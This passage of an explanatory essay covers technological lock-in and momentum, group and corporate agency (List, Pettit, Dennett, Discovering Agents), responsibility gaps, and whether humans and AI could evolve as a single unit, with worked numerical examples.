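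Suppose a government wants to keep B in use in the original market. When A is 21 ahead, a subsidy of just over 0.1 brings back the buyers who naturally prefer B. When A is 100 ahead, the same buyers need a subsidy of more than 8, and when it is 500 ahead, they need more than 48. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo lock-in. He added that buyers' expectations can make lock-in worse, since people who expect A to win have a reason to choose it now.

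The result depends on the benefit of extra adopters growing without limit. If that benefit could not exceed 1.5, it could never outweigh a difference of 2 in people's tastes, and both technologies would survive. The model also leaves out owners, who might sell B cheaply at first to gain adopters. A lead that looks permanent may also turn out to be temporary. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* gives Facebook against Myspace as an example of a company that got ahead and locked in a market, but Myspace had led before Facebook did.

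The best-known real example is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned this layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. He thought the industry had standardised too early on the wrong system. August Dvorak had patented a rival layout in 1936, and David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists to use it paid for itself within ten days.

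Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They pointed out that the Navy measured the Dvorak typists' progress from their first day to their last, but measured the QWERTY typists' progress from the average of their first four days to the average of their last four, which hid some of their improvement. In a later government test, typists who switched to Dvorak needed more than 25 days of training just to regain their old speed. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) separates the modest claim that the past influences the future from the dramatic one that it traps us in choices that no longer suit us. The keyboard evidence supports only the modest claim. Arthur's arithmetic is still correct, but one has to show case by case that the losing technology would have been better.

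### Bicycles and steamboat boilers

Arthur's buyers already know what each technology is worth to them. The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984) that people first have to settle what a technology is for. They studied the bicycle of the 1870s, whose rider sat above a huge front wheel. Athletic young men liked it because it was fast and risky, while many women and older men saw it only as dangerous. Designers therefore had several problems to solve, and for years they built many kinds of machine, including tricycles and bicycles with the large wheel at the back.

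The makers of the air-filled tyre offered it as a cure for vibration, which sporting cyclists didn't regard as a problem, and many people found it ugly. When riders with air tyres began to win races, sporting cyclists came to see the tyre as a way to go faster. Within a few years, the low bicycle with two equal wheels and air tyres had become the standard. Pinch and Bijker concluded that a design looks inevitable only after the groups that matter have agreed on the problem.

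The race results also fit Ellul's view, since once the cyclists had agreed to judge tyres by speed, the air tyre was better than the solid one as surely as 4 is greater than 3. Winner later raised a different objection to this kind of study, that it follows the groups that helped shape a design and tends to neglect people who had no say in it but had to live with the consequences.

The American philosopher Andrew Feenberg focuses more on those people. He holds that designs contain past political decisions that later engineers do not notice. In the first half of the nineteenth century, exploding boilers killed large numbers of passengers on American steamboats. Owners resisted safer designs because of the expense, until Congress imposed safety rules in 1852. Engineers then took "boiler" to mean one that met the rules, and they looked for efficiency within those limits. Feenberg concludes that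 people can democratise technology by changing the standards that designers take for granted. The council's minimum time per kilometre for food deliveries would work in the same way.

### Technological momentum

Steamboats exploded for decades before Congress acted, and by then there were hundreds of them and an industry to defend them. The American historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the way a technical system becomes harder to redirect as it grows. Society shapes a young system more than the system shapes society, but the balance later shifts because investors have put money into plant, engineers have built careers on one set of skills, and whole towns depend on the work.

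Hughes developed the idea from the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, engineers at the firm BASF learned to make ammonia under very high pressure, and wartime demand for explosives greatly enlarged their plants. After the war, the firm looked for other uses for its experts and equipment in high-pressure chemistry. It made methanol, and then tried to make petrol from coal, though this petrol cost far more than petrol from imported oil. In December 1933 IG Farben, the combine that BASF had joined, signed a contract in which the new Nazi government guaranteed it a price for synthetic petrol. In Winner's example, NASA was also looking for a mission, but Hughes explains more fully where the pressure came from and shows that a government still had to agree.

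Momentum therefore differs from a course fixed in advance, because people can still redirect a technology that has momentum, given enough effort and time. But they usually learn what a technology does only after it has spread. The British writer David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): people cannot foresee the need for change while change is easy, and by the time the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow. He recommended technologies that people can afford to reverse. In Arthur's example, a government that waits to see which technology is better may find that the subsidy required has risen from 0.1 to 48.

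### Military and economic competition

Many different societies end up with the same technologies, and neither lock-in nor momentum explains why. The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered an explanation in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), suggesting that the sociologists and the determinists may both be right, but at different scales. Someone who studies one workshop over ten years will find plenty of choices. Over centuries and continents, choices that leave a society weaker than its neighbours tend to disappear, because the society either copies the neighbours or loses to them. Dafoe called this mechanism military–economic adaptationism.

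For more than two centuries, Japan's rulers kept most foreigners and much foreign technology out. In 1853 American warships arrived and demanded trade. A new government took power in 1868, and within a few decades it had built railways, a conscript army and a modern navy. Its leaders acted because they had seen what happened to countries that couldn't defend themselves, not because anyone had proved that railways were better in general. Milner and Solstad argue more generally, in *Technological Change and the International System*, that competition between states makes leaders more willing to adopt policies that speed up new technology, because they fear attack or coercion.

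Ellul's theory lacked a reason why one measure of efficiency should override the others, and Dafoe's mechanism supplies it. The mechanism also limits the theory, because competition affects only the choices that help decide who wins, and it has little force where nobody is a serious rival. If Dafoe is right, people should be able to give up a technology when doing so barely weakens them against their rivals, and should find it very hard when it weakens them a lot.

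### Supersonic airliners

Ellul admitted that a single technique may run into a barrier, but added that engineers sometimes overcome it, as they had with the sound barrier. Airliners later broke the sound barrier too, but then returned to subsonic speeds. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, which could cross the Atlantic in about three and a half hours. President Kennedy announced an American rival the following year, and the Soviet Union built a third aircraft. At this stage competition for prestige and export sales drove all three programmes, much as Dafoe would expect. Concorde also had momentum almost from the start. When a new British government wanted to withdraw in 1964, it found that the treaty with France had no withdrawal clause.

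The main objection to supersonic airliners was noise. A supersonic aircraft drags a shock wave along the ground beneath it, which people hear as a loud bang. In 1964 the American government tested public tolerance by flying military jets over Oklahoma City, producing more than 1,200 booms in six months. About a quarter of the residents questioned said they could not learn to live with the booms. Environmental groups campaigned against the planned American airliner, economists doubted that it would be profitable, and Congress stopped funding it in March 1971. Two years later the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land. Only British Airways and Air France bought Concorde for regular service, and they retired it in 2003.

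This is less of a triumph for public choice than it seems, because airlines would probably have abandoned supersonic travel even without the protesters. Concorde carried about a hundred passengers and used a great deal of fuel, while a Boeing 747 carried more than three times as many at a much lower cost per passenger. Ellul could reply that technique had selected the 747 as the more efficient aircraft. But anyone who judged efficiency by speed would have predicted that Concorde would win, and Ellul gave no rule for telling in advance which measure of efficiency would prevail.

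The case fits Dafoe's argument better. The Americans lost nothing important by leaving supersonic passenger flight to Concorde, while air forces, whose pilots could die if their planes were too slow, kept their supersonic fighters. The ban on civil supersonic flight over land was a deliberate restraint that lasted more than fifty years. President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it in June 2025, partly, he said, because it had weakened the country's ability to compete.

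### Heritable human genome editing

Researchers have had CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for editing genes, since 2012, yet doctors don't edit the genes of human embryos. Commercial failure can't explain this, since nobody has yet tried to sell the procedure on any scale. Any edit, including a mistaken one, would pass to the child's descendants. When Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed 106 countries in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020), 75 prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, five of them with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it.

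In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui nevertheless announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Other scientists condemned him almost at once, partly because doctors already had safe ways to prevent a father with HIV from infecting his child. A third child from an edited embryo was born the next year. A court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

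The rules failed to prevent the experiment, and the authorities learned of it too late to stop the first births, but no race followed. Unlike the insurers' cuts, He's experiment took nothing from other clinics or countries. Most couples who risk passing on a serious genetic disease can already have embryos tested and choose a healthy one, so editing offers them little. Any advantage to a nation would take a generation to appear, too late to affect the next war or election.

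This kind of restraint could weaken if the advantages grew. If embryo editing reliably made children healthier or cleverer, parents might fear leaving their own behind, and governments might worry about what their rivals were doing. In 2025 two American companies, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. The law would have to change before they could use it in the United States, because Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to do so.

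Biological weapons are a harder test, because a country that gives them up may face an enemy that has kept them. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were among the first to sign a treaty banning them. The treaty had no inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme and ran it for about two more decades, as expected from Dafoe's mechanism. The United States suspected this but did not restart its own programme. It could take that risk because it still had nuclear weapons.

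## When does a group of people and machines count as an agent?

People say that the United States gave up biological weapons and that the Soviet Union cheated, as though each country were one person. They also say that a company wants faster deliveries, or that the market expects lower interest rates. Some of these remarks may be shorthand for what many individuals want or expect, while others may be literally true of the group. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for deciding which remarks are literally true. The tests give the same result for most firms, but different results for something as simple as a thermostat.

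### Predicting a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett started from the problem of predicting what a thing will do. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle work out its next move from the currents in its circuits, or from its program. It is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for the best move. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He thought that anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way has goals and beliefs, and that there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them.

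Attributing a goal to something must help us predict what it will do. Saying that a lectern wants to stay in the lecture hall doesn't help, because everyone already expects it to stay there. Dennett accepted a thermostat as a very simple case. He also denied that goals exist only in the observer's mind. He imagined Martians who could calculate every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as the broker telephoned an order for 500 shares. They would have missed something real if they didn't see that the broker could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market.

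In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List extends this reasoning to groups. Economists explain what firms do by assuming that they pursue profit, and scholars of international relations explain the Cold War by assuming that each superpower had aims and a strategy. List argues that if these scholars can't explain such behavior any other way, we have a provisional reason to believe that firms and states really are agents, much as physicists have reason to believe in gravity. The pedestrians on a street don't qualify, and neither do workers who go on strike together, since their individual goals explain what they do.

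But List treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency. In his view, an agent must have an internal state that represents how the world is, another that represents how it should be, and the ability to act on both. Alchian's motorists show why one might want this stricter definition. None of the drivers leaving Chicago looked for petrol, but an observer who assumed that the traffic was looking for it would predict the route very well, even after somebody moved the petrol.

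### Three judges

To have beliefs in List's sense, a group needs a way to form them from its members' beliefs, which is harder than it sounds. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2004) describe a court of three judges that must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. He is liable only if there was a valid contract (P) and he breached it (Q).

| | P: valid contract | Q: breach | P and Q: liable |
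|---|---|---|---|
| **First judge** | yes | yes | yes |
| **Second judge** | yes | no | no |
| **Third judge** | no | yes | no |
| **Majority** | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both parts and rejects the whole.

A cleverer method of counting votes wouldn't help, because List and Pettit proved that no procedure can meet a few modest requirements at once. The procedure must work for any consistent opinions the members hold, and must count all members equally. It must settle each question by the votes on that question alone, using the same rule for every question. The group's resulting judgements must be consistent, leave nothing undecided and include whatever follows from them.

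The table is enough to prove this for three judges. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept that "P and Q" is false. Since the rule treats all judges and all questions alike, the court must either accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it also contradicts itself, because rejecting the claim that "P and Q" is false commits it to holding that "P and Q" is true, and it has rejected P.

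A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give something up. It could let one member decide everything, leave questions open until everyone agrees, or vote on P and Q separately and deduce the rest. Under the last option, the court would find the defendant liable, although two of its three judges think he isn't.

A group that votes separately on three conditions can reach a judgement that none of its members holds. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), Pettit imagined a company whose employees own it and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to buy it if the danger is serious, the device works, and they can bear the loss of pay. One employee doubts the danger, another doubts the device, and a third doubts that they can bear the loss. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the company buys the device, although all three employees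 would have voted against it. An observer trying to predict what such a company will do needs to know its procedure and what it has already decided, because its members' opinions on the final question would be misleading.

Members can also exploit a procedure. If the second judge knows that the court will deduce its verdict from the votes on each issue, and he wants the defendant to escape, he can pretend to think there was no valid contract. The court then finds, by two votes to one, that there was none, and the defendant escapes. Two of the three judges privately reject that finding, so anyone who wants to predict the court has to study the judges after all. This is a serious objection to saying that the group thinks for itself. It probably has less force where members must defend their votes in writing and stand by them in later cases, as judges usually must.

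### A mouse, a rock and a thermostat

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposed an experimental test for agents, which it defines roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water as well as anything could, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

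Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can aim left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves as it intended with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. A mouse that aims right can get the cheese by arriving on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there instead:

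0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If it aims left, its chance is

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

So it aims right. If the experimenters instead put the cheese on the right with probability 0.1, the two results swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will aim left. It should also aim left if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. If a mouse keeps aiming right in all these conditions, it was only lucky in the first one.

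The experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants. They could give it the cheese equally often whichever square it reaches. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it wanted the right-hand square only as a way to get the cheese.

A thermostat fails this test. If somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, and the room would get colder. But if the designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built a thermostat that did the opposite, so the thermostat and its designers together do adapt. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple systems often owe most of their goal-directedness to the process that created them. The same applies to many AI programs that learn by trial and reward. Training would produce a different program if actions had different results, but a finished program that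 no longer learns generally wouldn't adapt. A program that keeps adjusting to results while it works might pass the test by itself.

Dennett counts a thermostat as an agent because he asks how to predict it in the conditions it normally meets, while Kenton and colleagues exclude it because they ask what it would do in conditions it wasn't made for. Their question is more useful to anyone who wants to redirect a system, since answering it shows who has to learn about a change before the system behaves differently.

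The answer also depends on how finely the experimenters describe the system. Kenton and colleagues consider a learning program with two parts, one that chooses actions and one that estimates how good they are. The parts are two agents with different goals in a detailed description and one agent in a coarser description, and both descriptions are accurate. Similarly, a company's competitors could describe it as one agent, while its personnel department could describe each employee as a separate agent.

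### A firm, a market and the delivery platform

An ordinary firm is an agent by all three tests. Suppose customers of the food-delivery company start to care more about punctuality than speed. An observer who knows only that the company wants profit can predict that it will quote longer times. The directors have a procedure for reaching a decision that binds even those who voted against it. Like the mouse, the company would also change its policy if it learned that customers' preferences had changed. Firms that never respond to anything are an exception. If the owner of one of Alchian's workshops employs ten people per machine regardless of wages, and happens to make money, his workshop resembles the rock.

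Employees rarely want exactly what their company wants. Companies spend money on bonuses, audits and supervisors to correct the difference, and they do it again when they replace the staff. This is good evidence that the firm has a goal that doesn't depend on what particular employees want, and it is a reply to the objection that the people in a firm do all the adapting. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can't distinguish one agent from two that share a goal, but a firm and its employees rarely share exactly the same one.

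Markets are harder to classify. A market clearly fails List and Pettit's test because it has no procedure for reaching a judgement. It also lacks the capacity for commitment, one of five elements of group agency that Pettit (2023) distinguishes, since nobody can sign a contract with the tin market or sue it for breaking one. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They list seven capacities, including representing one's surroundings, planning and learning from results, and count even a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room as a modest agent. Prices reflect scarcity and change with events, but a market doesn't plan or choose among possible actions.

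Hayek thought that markets have no ends of their own, but they can behave as if they did. Suppose three buyers would pay up to 10, 7 and 4 for a tonne of tin, and three mines can each produce a tonne at costs of 3, 5 and 8. At a price of 6, two buyers and two mines trade. The buyers value the tin at 17 and the mines spend 8, so the traders gain 9 in total, and no other set of trades would give them more. Then the second mine floods, and its cost rises from 5 to 9. The price rises to somewhere between 7 and 8, and only one buyer and one mine trade, for a total gain of 7, which is again the largest possible. A planner trying to maximize the total gain would have made the same change, so the market appears to have adapted as the mouse did.

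To test whether the market itself has this goal, we need a change that affects the market's supposed goal and its members' goals differently. Suppose the flooded mine recovers and one person buys all three mines. The largest possible total gain is 9 again, so a market with the goal of maximising it would trade two tonnes. But if the owner has to charge every buyer the same price, she earns 7 by selling one tonne at 10 (10 − 3) and only 6 by selling two tonnes at 7 (14 − 8), so she sells one. This maximises her profit, not the total gain. Trade maximised the total gain earlier only because competition made it coincide with the members' interests.

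The market might have a different goal, perhaps growth, as Nick Land believes. Anyone defending this view would have to name the goal beforehand and find a case in which the market pursues it against its members' interests. Until somebody does, it is better to say that the members adapt in pursuit of their own goals and the market has none. The market also has nothing like the firm's auditors and supervisors. A competition authority could break up the mining monopoly, but it would be acting from outside. If we count the authority and the legislature behind it as parts of the system, the whole may well pursue a goal, for the same reason that a thermostat and its designers do when taken together.

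The delivery platform includes a firm and people who deal with that firm much as they would in a market. The dispatch program would keep copying recent trip times even if predictions that were too short began to drive customers away. It would change only after the managers noticed the problem, so it is an agent only together with them. If the company had software retrain the program every night on whether customers came back, the program and the retraining software together could adapt before any manager noticed.

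The whole platform, including its riders, restaurants and customers, has no way of forming a joint judgement, and its members want different things. It causes accidents but does not pursue them, since its managers would surely accept a free device that prevented accidents without slowing the riders down.

### Explaining a practice by its benefits

A more determined critic might insist that the accidents continue because they serve the company, by scaring off cautious riders who would have been slow. Social scientists have often explained practices by benefits of this kind. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) and later works, the philosopher Jon Elster argued that most of these explanations are incomplete. In his view, a benefit that nobody intended or noticed can explain a practice only if the benefit helps to keep the practice going. He complained that many Marxists showed only that an institution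 was useful to capitalists, as if that were enough to explain why it existed.

The twenty delivery apps that set their times at random meet Elster's demand, because the apps with short times attract the customers who keep them in business. The claim about frightened riders doesn't meet it yet. Even if the company gains when cautious riders leave, someone would have to show how this gain leads to more accidents.

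G. A. Cohen, a Canadian philosopher and one of the Marxists whom Elster criticised, had argued in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978) that societies have the economic institutions they do because those institutions help production to develop. He replied to Elster that people can have good evidence for such an explanation before they know the mechanism. Naturalists before Darwin had reason to believe that animals have certain organs because the organs are useful, although they did not yet know of natural selection. The evidence would be that a practice regularly appears where it would be useful and not elsewhere. Elster answered that this pattern might have some other cause.

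The experiment with the mouse suggests how to decide between them. If an investigator removes only the benefit and the practice disappears, then Cohen is right that the benefit explains the practice, even if no one knows how. But historians can't rerun feudalism with different consequences. Without an experiment, knowing the mechanism is the best way to avoid mistaking a coincidence for an explanation.

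### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The British cyberneticist Stafford Beer, who helped design a computer network for managing the Chilean economy under President Allende, was impatient with this kind of caution. He held that "the purpose of a system is what it does", because he saw no point in claiming that a system's purpose is something it constantly fails to do. He meant this as a starting point for people studying an organisation, who he thought should look at its results before considering anyone's good intentions.

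Scott Alexander criticised the maxim in *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does* (2025). He pointed out that a cancer hospital may cure two thirds of its patients without that being its purpose, and that the Ukrainian army's purpose wasn't to spend years in a stalemate with Russia. Obstacles and opponents often prevent organisations from doing what they are trying to do, and everything they do has side effects. Defenders of Beer replied that he never meant the maxim so literally, and that it is still a useful warning about organisations that fail at their official task for decades.

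Both sides have a point, and the test in *Discovering Agents* separates the good uses of Beer's maxim from the bad ones. If a new drug could cure more of the hospital's patients, the doctors would start to prescribe it, which they wouldn't do if they were aiming to cure only two thirds. Now suppose the delivery company's posters say "Safety first", but the managers change the program the same afternoon when orders fall by 5% and only order more posters when injuries double. Beer would have been right to doubt that safety was among the company's purposes, and the difference in how the managers respond is better evidence for that than the number of injuries.

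### Corporations as "slow AI"

In December 2017 two science-fiction writers separately compared corporations to the dangerous machines that technologists were warning about. Charles Stross told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that corporations are old, slow AIs. He compared them to the machine in a philosophers' thought experiment that pursues its one goal until it has turned the world into paper clips. Ted Chiang, in an article for BuzzFeed News, discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang suggested that technologists found this believable because their own companies already pursued growth in the same way. He wrote that the machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. In his view, the people who run companies have that ability, but capitalism doesn't reward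 them for using it.

List makes a similar comparison, but without alarm. He suggests that organised groups are already a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people and procedures instead of electronics. The employee-owned company that bought a safety device against everyone's wishes, for example, was following a procedure much like a program. List's view follows naturally if agency depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of.

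Critics have mostly objected to the conclusions that people draw from the comparison. In *Maybe the Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander replied to Chiang that even if technologists fear AI because it reminds them of their companies, this doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. Other writers on AI risk, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, have stressed that a corporation is rarely much wiser than its wisest employees. In a 1999 chess match that supports this view, Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move and had strong young players to advise them. But organisations do sometimes achieve what no individual could, such as designing an airliner.

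The most important difference between a corporation and an agent made entirely of software is probably that the corporation's parts include people, who can resign, leak a document to a newspaper or refuse an order. A company that wants to do something monstrous has to find people who will do it. Companies also act slowly enough, at least some of the time, for courts and legislatures to keep up. So although there is good reason to call a corporation an artificial agent, we can learn less about software agents from living with corporations than Stross implied.

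### Gaps in responsibility

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized within minutes, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but no court held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List uses the case to illustrate a responsibility gap, which occurs when an organisation or machine does something for which a human would have been to blame, but the organisation or machine cannot be held responsible and no person is fully to blame.

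List argues that individuals answer for a group's actions only through their own part in carrying out the action, authorising it or designing the organisation. On the delivery platform, a manager chose the target, the directors approved it, and an engineer wrote the program. Each may have been a little careless, and their combined blame may be less than one person would deserve for deliberately hurrying riders through red lights.

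List's remedy is to hold the company itself responsible. For this, he requires that the company can make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, that it has the information it needs, and that it controls what it does. Being an agent isn't enough, since a dog is an agent but isn't held responsible for its actions. A company with a working ethics committee may meet List's conditions even if some of its employees don't. He thinks regulators should let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if they are set up to meet these conditions.

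List proposes much the same rule for AI. Regulators would permit autonomous systems in fields such as medicine, finance and war only if the systems could make moral judgements, or if somebody had agreed in advance to accept liability. In the second case, the owner or operator might face strict liability, which means paying for any harm even without being at fault. He wants to prevent companies from handing risky decisions to a machine and then claiming that "the algorithm did it".

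*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on his article, rejects both conditions. Nobody knows how to build a machine with moral judgement, and people could die while we wait for one. A diagnostic program that makes fewer mistakes than doctors would be worth using even if it understood nothing about ethics, and regulators could test it regularly and withdraw it if it became dangerous.

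The comment objects to transferring liability because the gap exists only when nobody is fully to blame. To fill it, the law must make somebody pay for more than their share, and the sums could be enormous if an autonomous weapon attacked the wrong target. A company at least has directors who accepted legal duties when they took the job, whereas an AI system has no members, and its programmers may be unable to predict its behavior after it has learned from new data for a year. If the law makes the developer's company pay anyway, it is applying ordinary corporate responsibility rather than a rule specific to AI. For medical AI, the comment recommends no-fault insurance, which would compensate injured patients without anyone having to take the blame.

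This argument is more convincing about blame than about money. Suppose that longer predicted times would cost the delivery company 100,000 a year in lost orders and prevent ten injuries. If the company has to pay 15,000 for every injury, lengthening the times saves it 150,000, so it will lengthen them even if its managers feel no guilt. If an insurance fund pays the riders and charges every delivery company the same premium, the riders receive just as much, but the company saves nothing by protecting them. Charging higher premiums to companies with more injuries would restore the incentive, but only by making companies pay for harm that may not have been their fault, which is the comment's reason for calling strict liability unfair.

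## Are people and AI evolving into a single unit?

A company can be an agent without reproducing. Evolutionary biologists are interested in whether a group reproduces as a whole, because natural selection can then act on the group as well as on its members. Bee colonies reproduce this way, but most companies don't. Some biologists argue that people and AI systems could come to reproduce as a unit, while others fear that AI will evolve separately from people and at their expense. Both sides draw on the history of domestication, where it is surprisingly hard to say whether people or the species they domesticated were in control.

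### Wheat and the people who grow it

In *Sapiens* (2014), the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari popularized the claim that wheat domesticated people. Ten thousand years ago wheat was a wild grass in one part of the Middle East, and today it covers more than two million square kilometres. People cleared stones for it, carried water to it and guarded it, and Harari thinks most of them worked harder and ate worse than foragers had. He points out that "domesticate" comes from the Latin word for house, and that people, not wheat, ended up living in houses.

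Archaeology supports part of this. An ear of wild wheat breaks apart when it ripens and drops its grain. A mutation that keeps the ear whole is a handicap in the wild, but people who cut the stalks lose the loose grain and carry the whole ears home. If they sow some of that grain, the mutation becomes more common every year. Gordon Hillman and Stuart Davies calculated in 1990 that steady harvesting could have transformed wheat in as little as 20 to 30 years. But Ken-ichi Tanno and George Willcox examined charred wheat from sites in Syria and Turkey in 2006 and found that the change had taken more than a thousand years. The early farmers were probably not trying to breed anything. Skeletons also partly support Harari's account. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues found in 2022 that, relative to the heights their genes would predict, early European farmers were nearly 4 cm shorter than the hunter-gatherers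 before them.

The claim about houses is weaker. People of the Natufian culture, on the eastern shore of the Mediterranean, lived in villages thousands of years before anyone grew domesticated wheat, as Harari acknowledges. Farmers could also give up cereals. Chris Stevens and Dorian Fuller argued in 2012 that people in Britain largely stopped growing them a few centuries after farming arrived, lived on cattle and wild foods such as hazelnuts, and returned to cereals on a large scale only in the Bronze Age. The population seems to have fallen at about the same time as they stopped, so people may have been able to give up wheat but suffered for it.

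Modern wheat would hardly survive without people to sow it, and billions of people would go hungry without wheat. This mutual dependence doesn't show whether people direct wheat or wheat directs people. It is more useful to ask which can change the other on purpose. In the 1950s the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug began crossing Mexican wheat with a short-stemmed Japanese variety, because tall plants fell over under the weight of their own grain. Breeders therefore have some control over wheat. Wheat also influences people, but it doesn't control them, because it can't change them on purpose.

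Most farmers in history had much less control than Borlaug. Once a valley held more people than foraging could feed, no family could return to it. Wheat limited what these farmers could do, though it had no purpose of its own. The treatise in Butler's *Erewhon* similarly warned about a population that had grown by relying on steam.

Specialists disagree about what domestication is. Spengler and Oliveira (2026) largely agree with a complaint that one recent definition removes the distinction between domesticated species and synanthropic ones, which live alongside people as house mice do. Under a definition that broad, a species can be domesticated even if nobody set out to tame it.

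### What selection needs

The American biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual conditions for natural selection in 1970. The members of a population must differ from one another, their offspring must resemble them, and their differences must affect how many offspring they leave. These conditions don't refer to genes or bodies, so they can apply to a group as well as to an animal. If something meets them as a whole, biologists call it an evolutionary individual.

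In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey uses honeybee hives as an example of groups that reproduce. Hives differ from one another, and a successful hive produces new hives that resemble it because their bees descend from the same queen. Human societies also differ, and one may expand and replace another, but they don't produce offspring societies in the same way. Rainey compares this replacement to grey squirrels driving out red squirrels in Britain.

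A made-up example shows why inheritance matters. Suppose 100 households of type X manage their money, health care and schooling through one kind of AI assistant, and 100 of type Y use another kind. Each X household leaves three successor households when the children grow up, and each Y household leaves two. The types of the 500 new households depend on how the children get their assistants.

| | X households | Y households | Share of X |
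|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| **Next generation, if children inherit their parents' type** | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| **Next generation, if children choose at random** | 250 | 250 | 50% |

X households are equally fertile in both cases, but their fertility changes the mix of households only if children keep their parents' type. With full inheritance, X reaches 69% in the next generation (900 of 1,300 households) and eventually takes over.

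Most real cases would lie in between. If half the children inherit their parents' type and the other half choose at random, X rises to 55% in one generation and levels off at about 59%, where the random choices undo what selection gains in each generation.

The assistants' supplier could also end the process overnight. If a software update turned every Y assistant into an X assistant, the share of X would jump to 100%, but selection among households would not have caused the jump. Selection would also have no variation left to act on.

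Inheritance alone doesn't make the household and its assistant a unit. Perhaps the people with X assistants would have had large families with any assistant, and X assistants are spreading only because parents hand them down. Selection can shape the pair as a unit only if the number of successors it has depends on how the people and the assistant work together.

### Bacteria in wells, and assistants from one's parents

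Rainey wanted to explain how two separate things could begin to reproduce together. Natural selection can't explain how this starts, because it can't act on the pair until the pair already reproduces. He proposes that their surroundings can make them reproduce together at first, which he calls ecological scaffolding.

His laboratory tried this with two strains of a bacterium that were identical except that one glowed green and the other red. The experimenters put equal numbers of both into 60 small wells, so each well looked yellow. Every two days they discarded half the wells, took two samples of about 100 cells from each of the others, and used each sample to start a new well. When they chose the surviving wells at random, the green cells, which grow slightly faster, had taken over after 35 rounds. When they kept the yellowest wells instead, the mixture lasted. The wells were therefore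 evolving as wholes, although the bacteria could not reproduce as a group and the experimenters had to start each new well for them.

Rainey expects that, with more time, selection would favour cells that keep the balance by themselves, and the experimenters could then stop choosing. A mathematical model supports this prediction, but the experiment he reports shows only that an outside rule can maintain a mixture even though one half grows faster than the other.

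For people and AI, the outside rule could be a law. Rainey imagines a government that requires everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs onto their children's devices. Children already resemble their parents, and under this law their assistants would resemble their parents' assistants, so selection could act on person and assistant together without the AI entering anyone's genes. He thinks this already happens to a small extent when parents pass on old phones with the apps and subscriptions still on them.

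Parents handed down tools long before they handed down phones, and Rainey considers whether the same argument applies to hammers. He grants that hammers have affected who survives, and that their design has changed along with the people who use them. But a hammer doesn't learn from its owner or respond to what the owner does, and he thinks people and an AI that does both could come to depend on each other much faster.

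Selection among households would still be slow. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, while 35 human generations of 25 years would take 875 years. If companies replaced their AI models once a year, an assistant would go through 25 models between parent and child, and something of the parents' version would have to survive every replacement. People may well come to depend on AI much sooner, but through habit and learning, which don't require selection among households.

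Rainey's own worry is that a state, or a religious or political movement, could make the rule, altering what passes from parent to child to serve its aims. In the laboratory, the experimenters set the rule that yellow wells would survive, and neither strain of bacteria could influence it.

### The merger that formed complex cells

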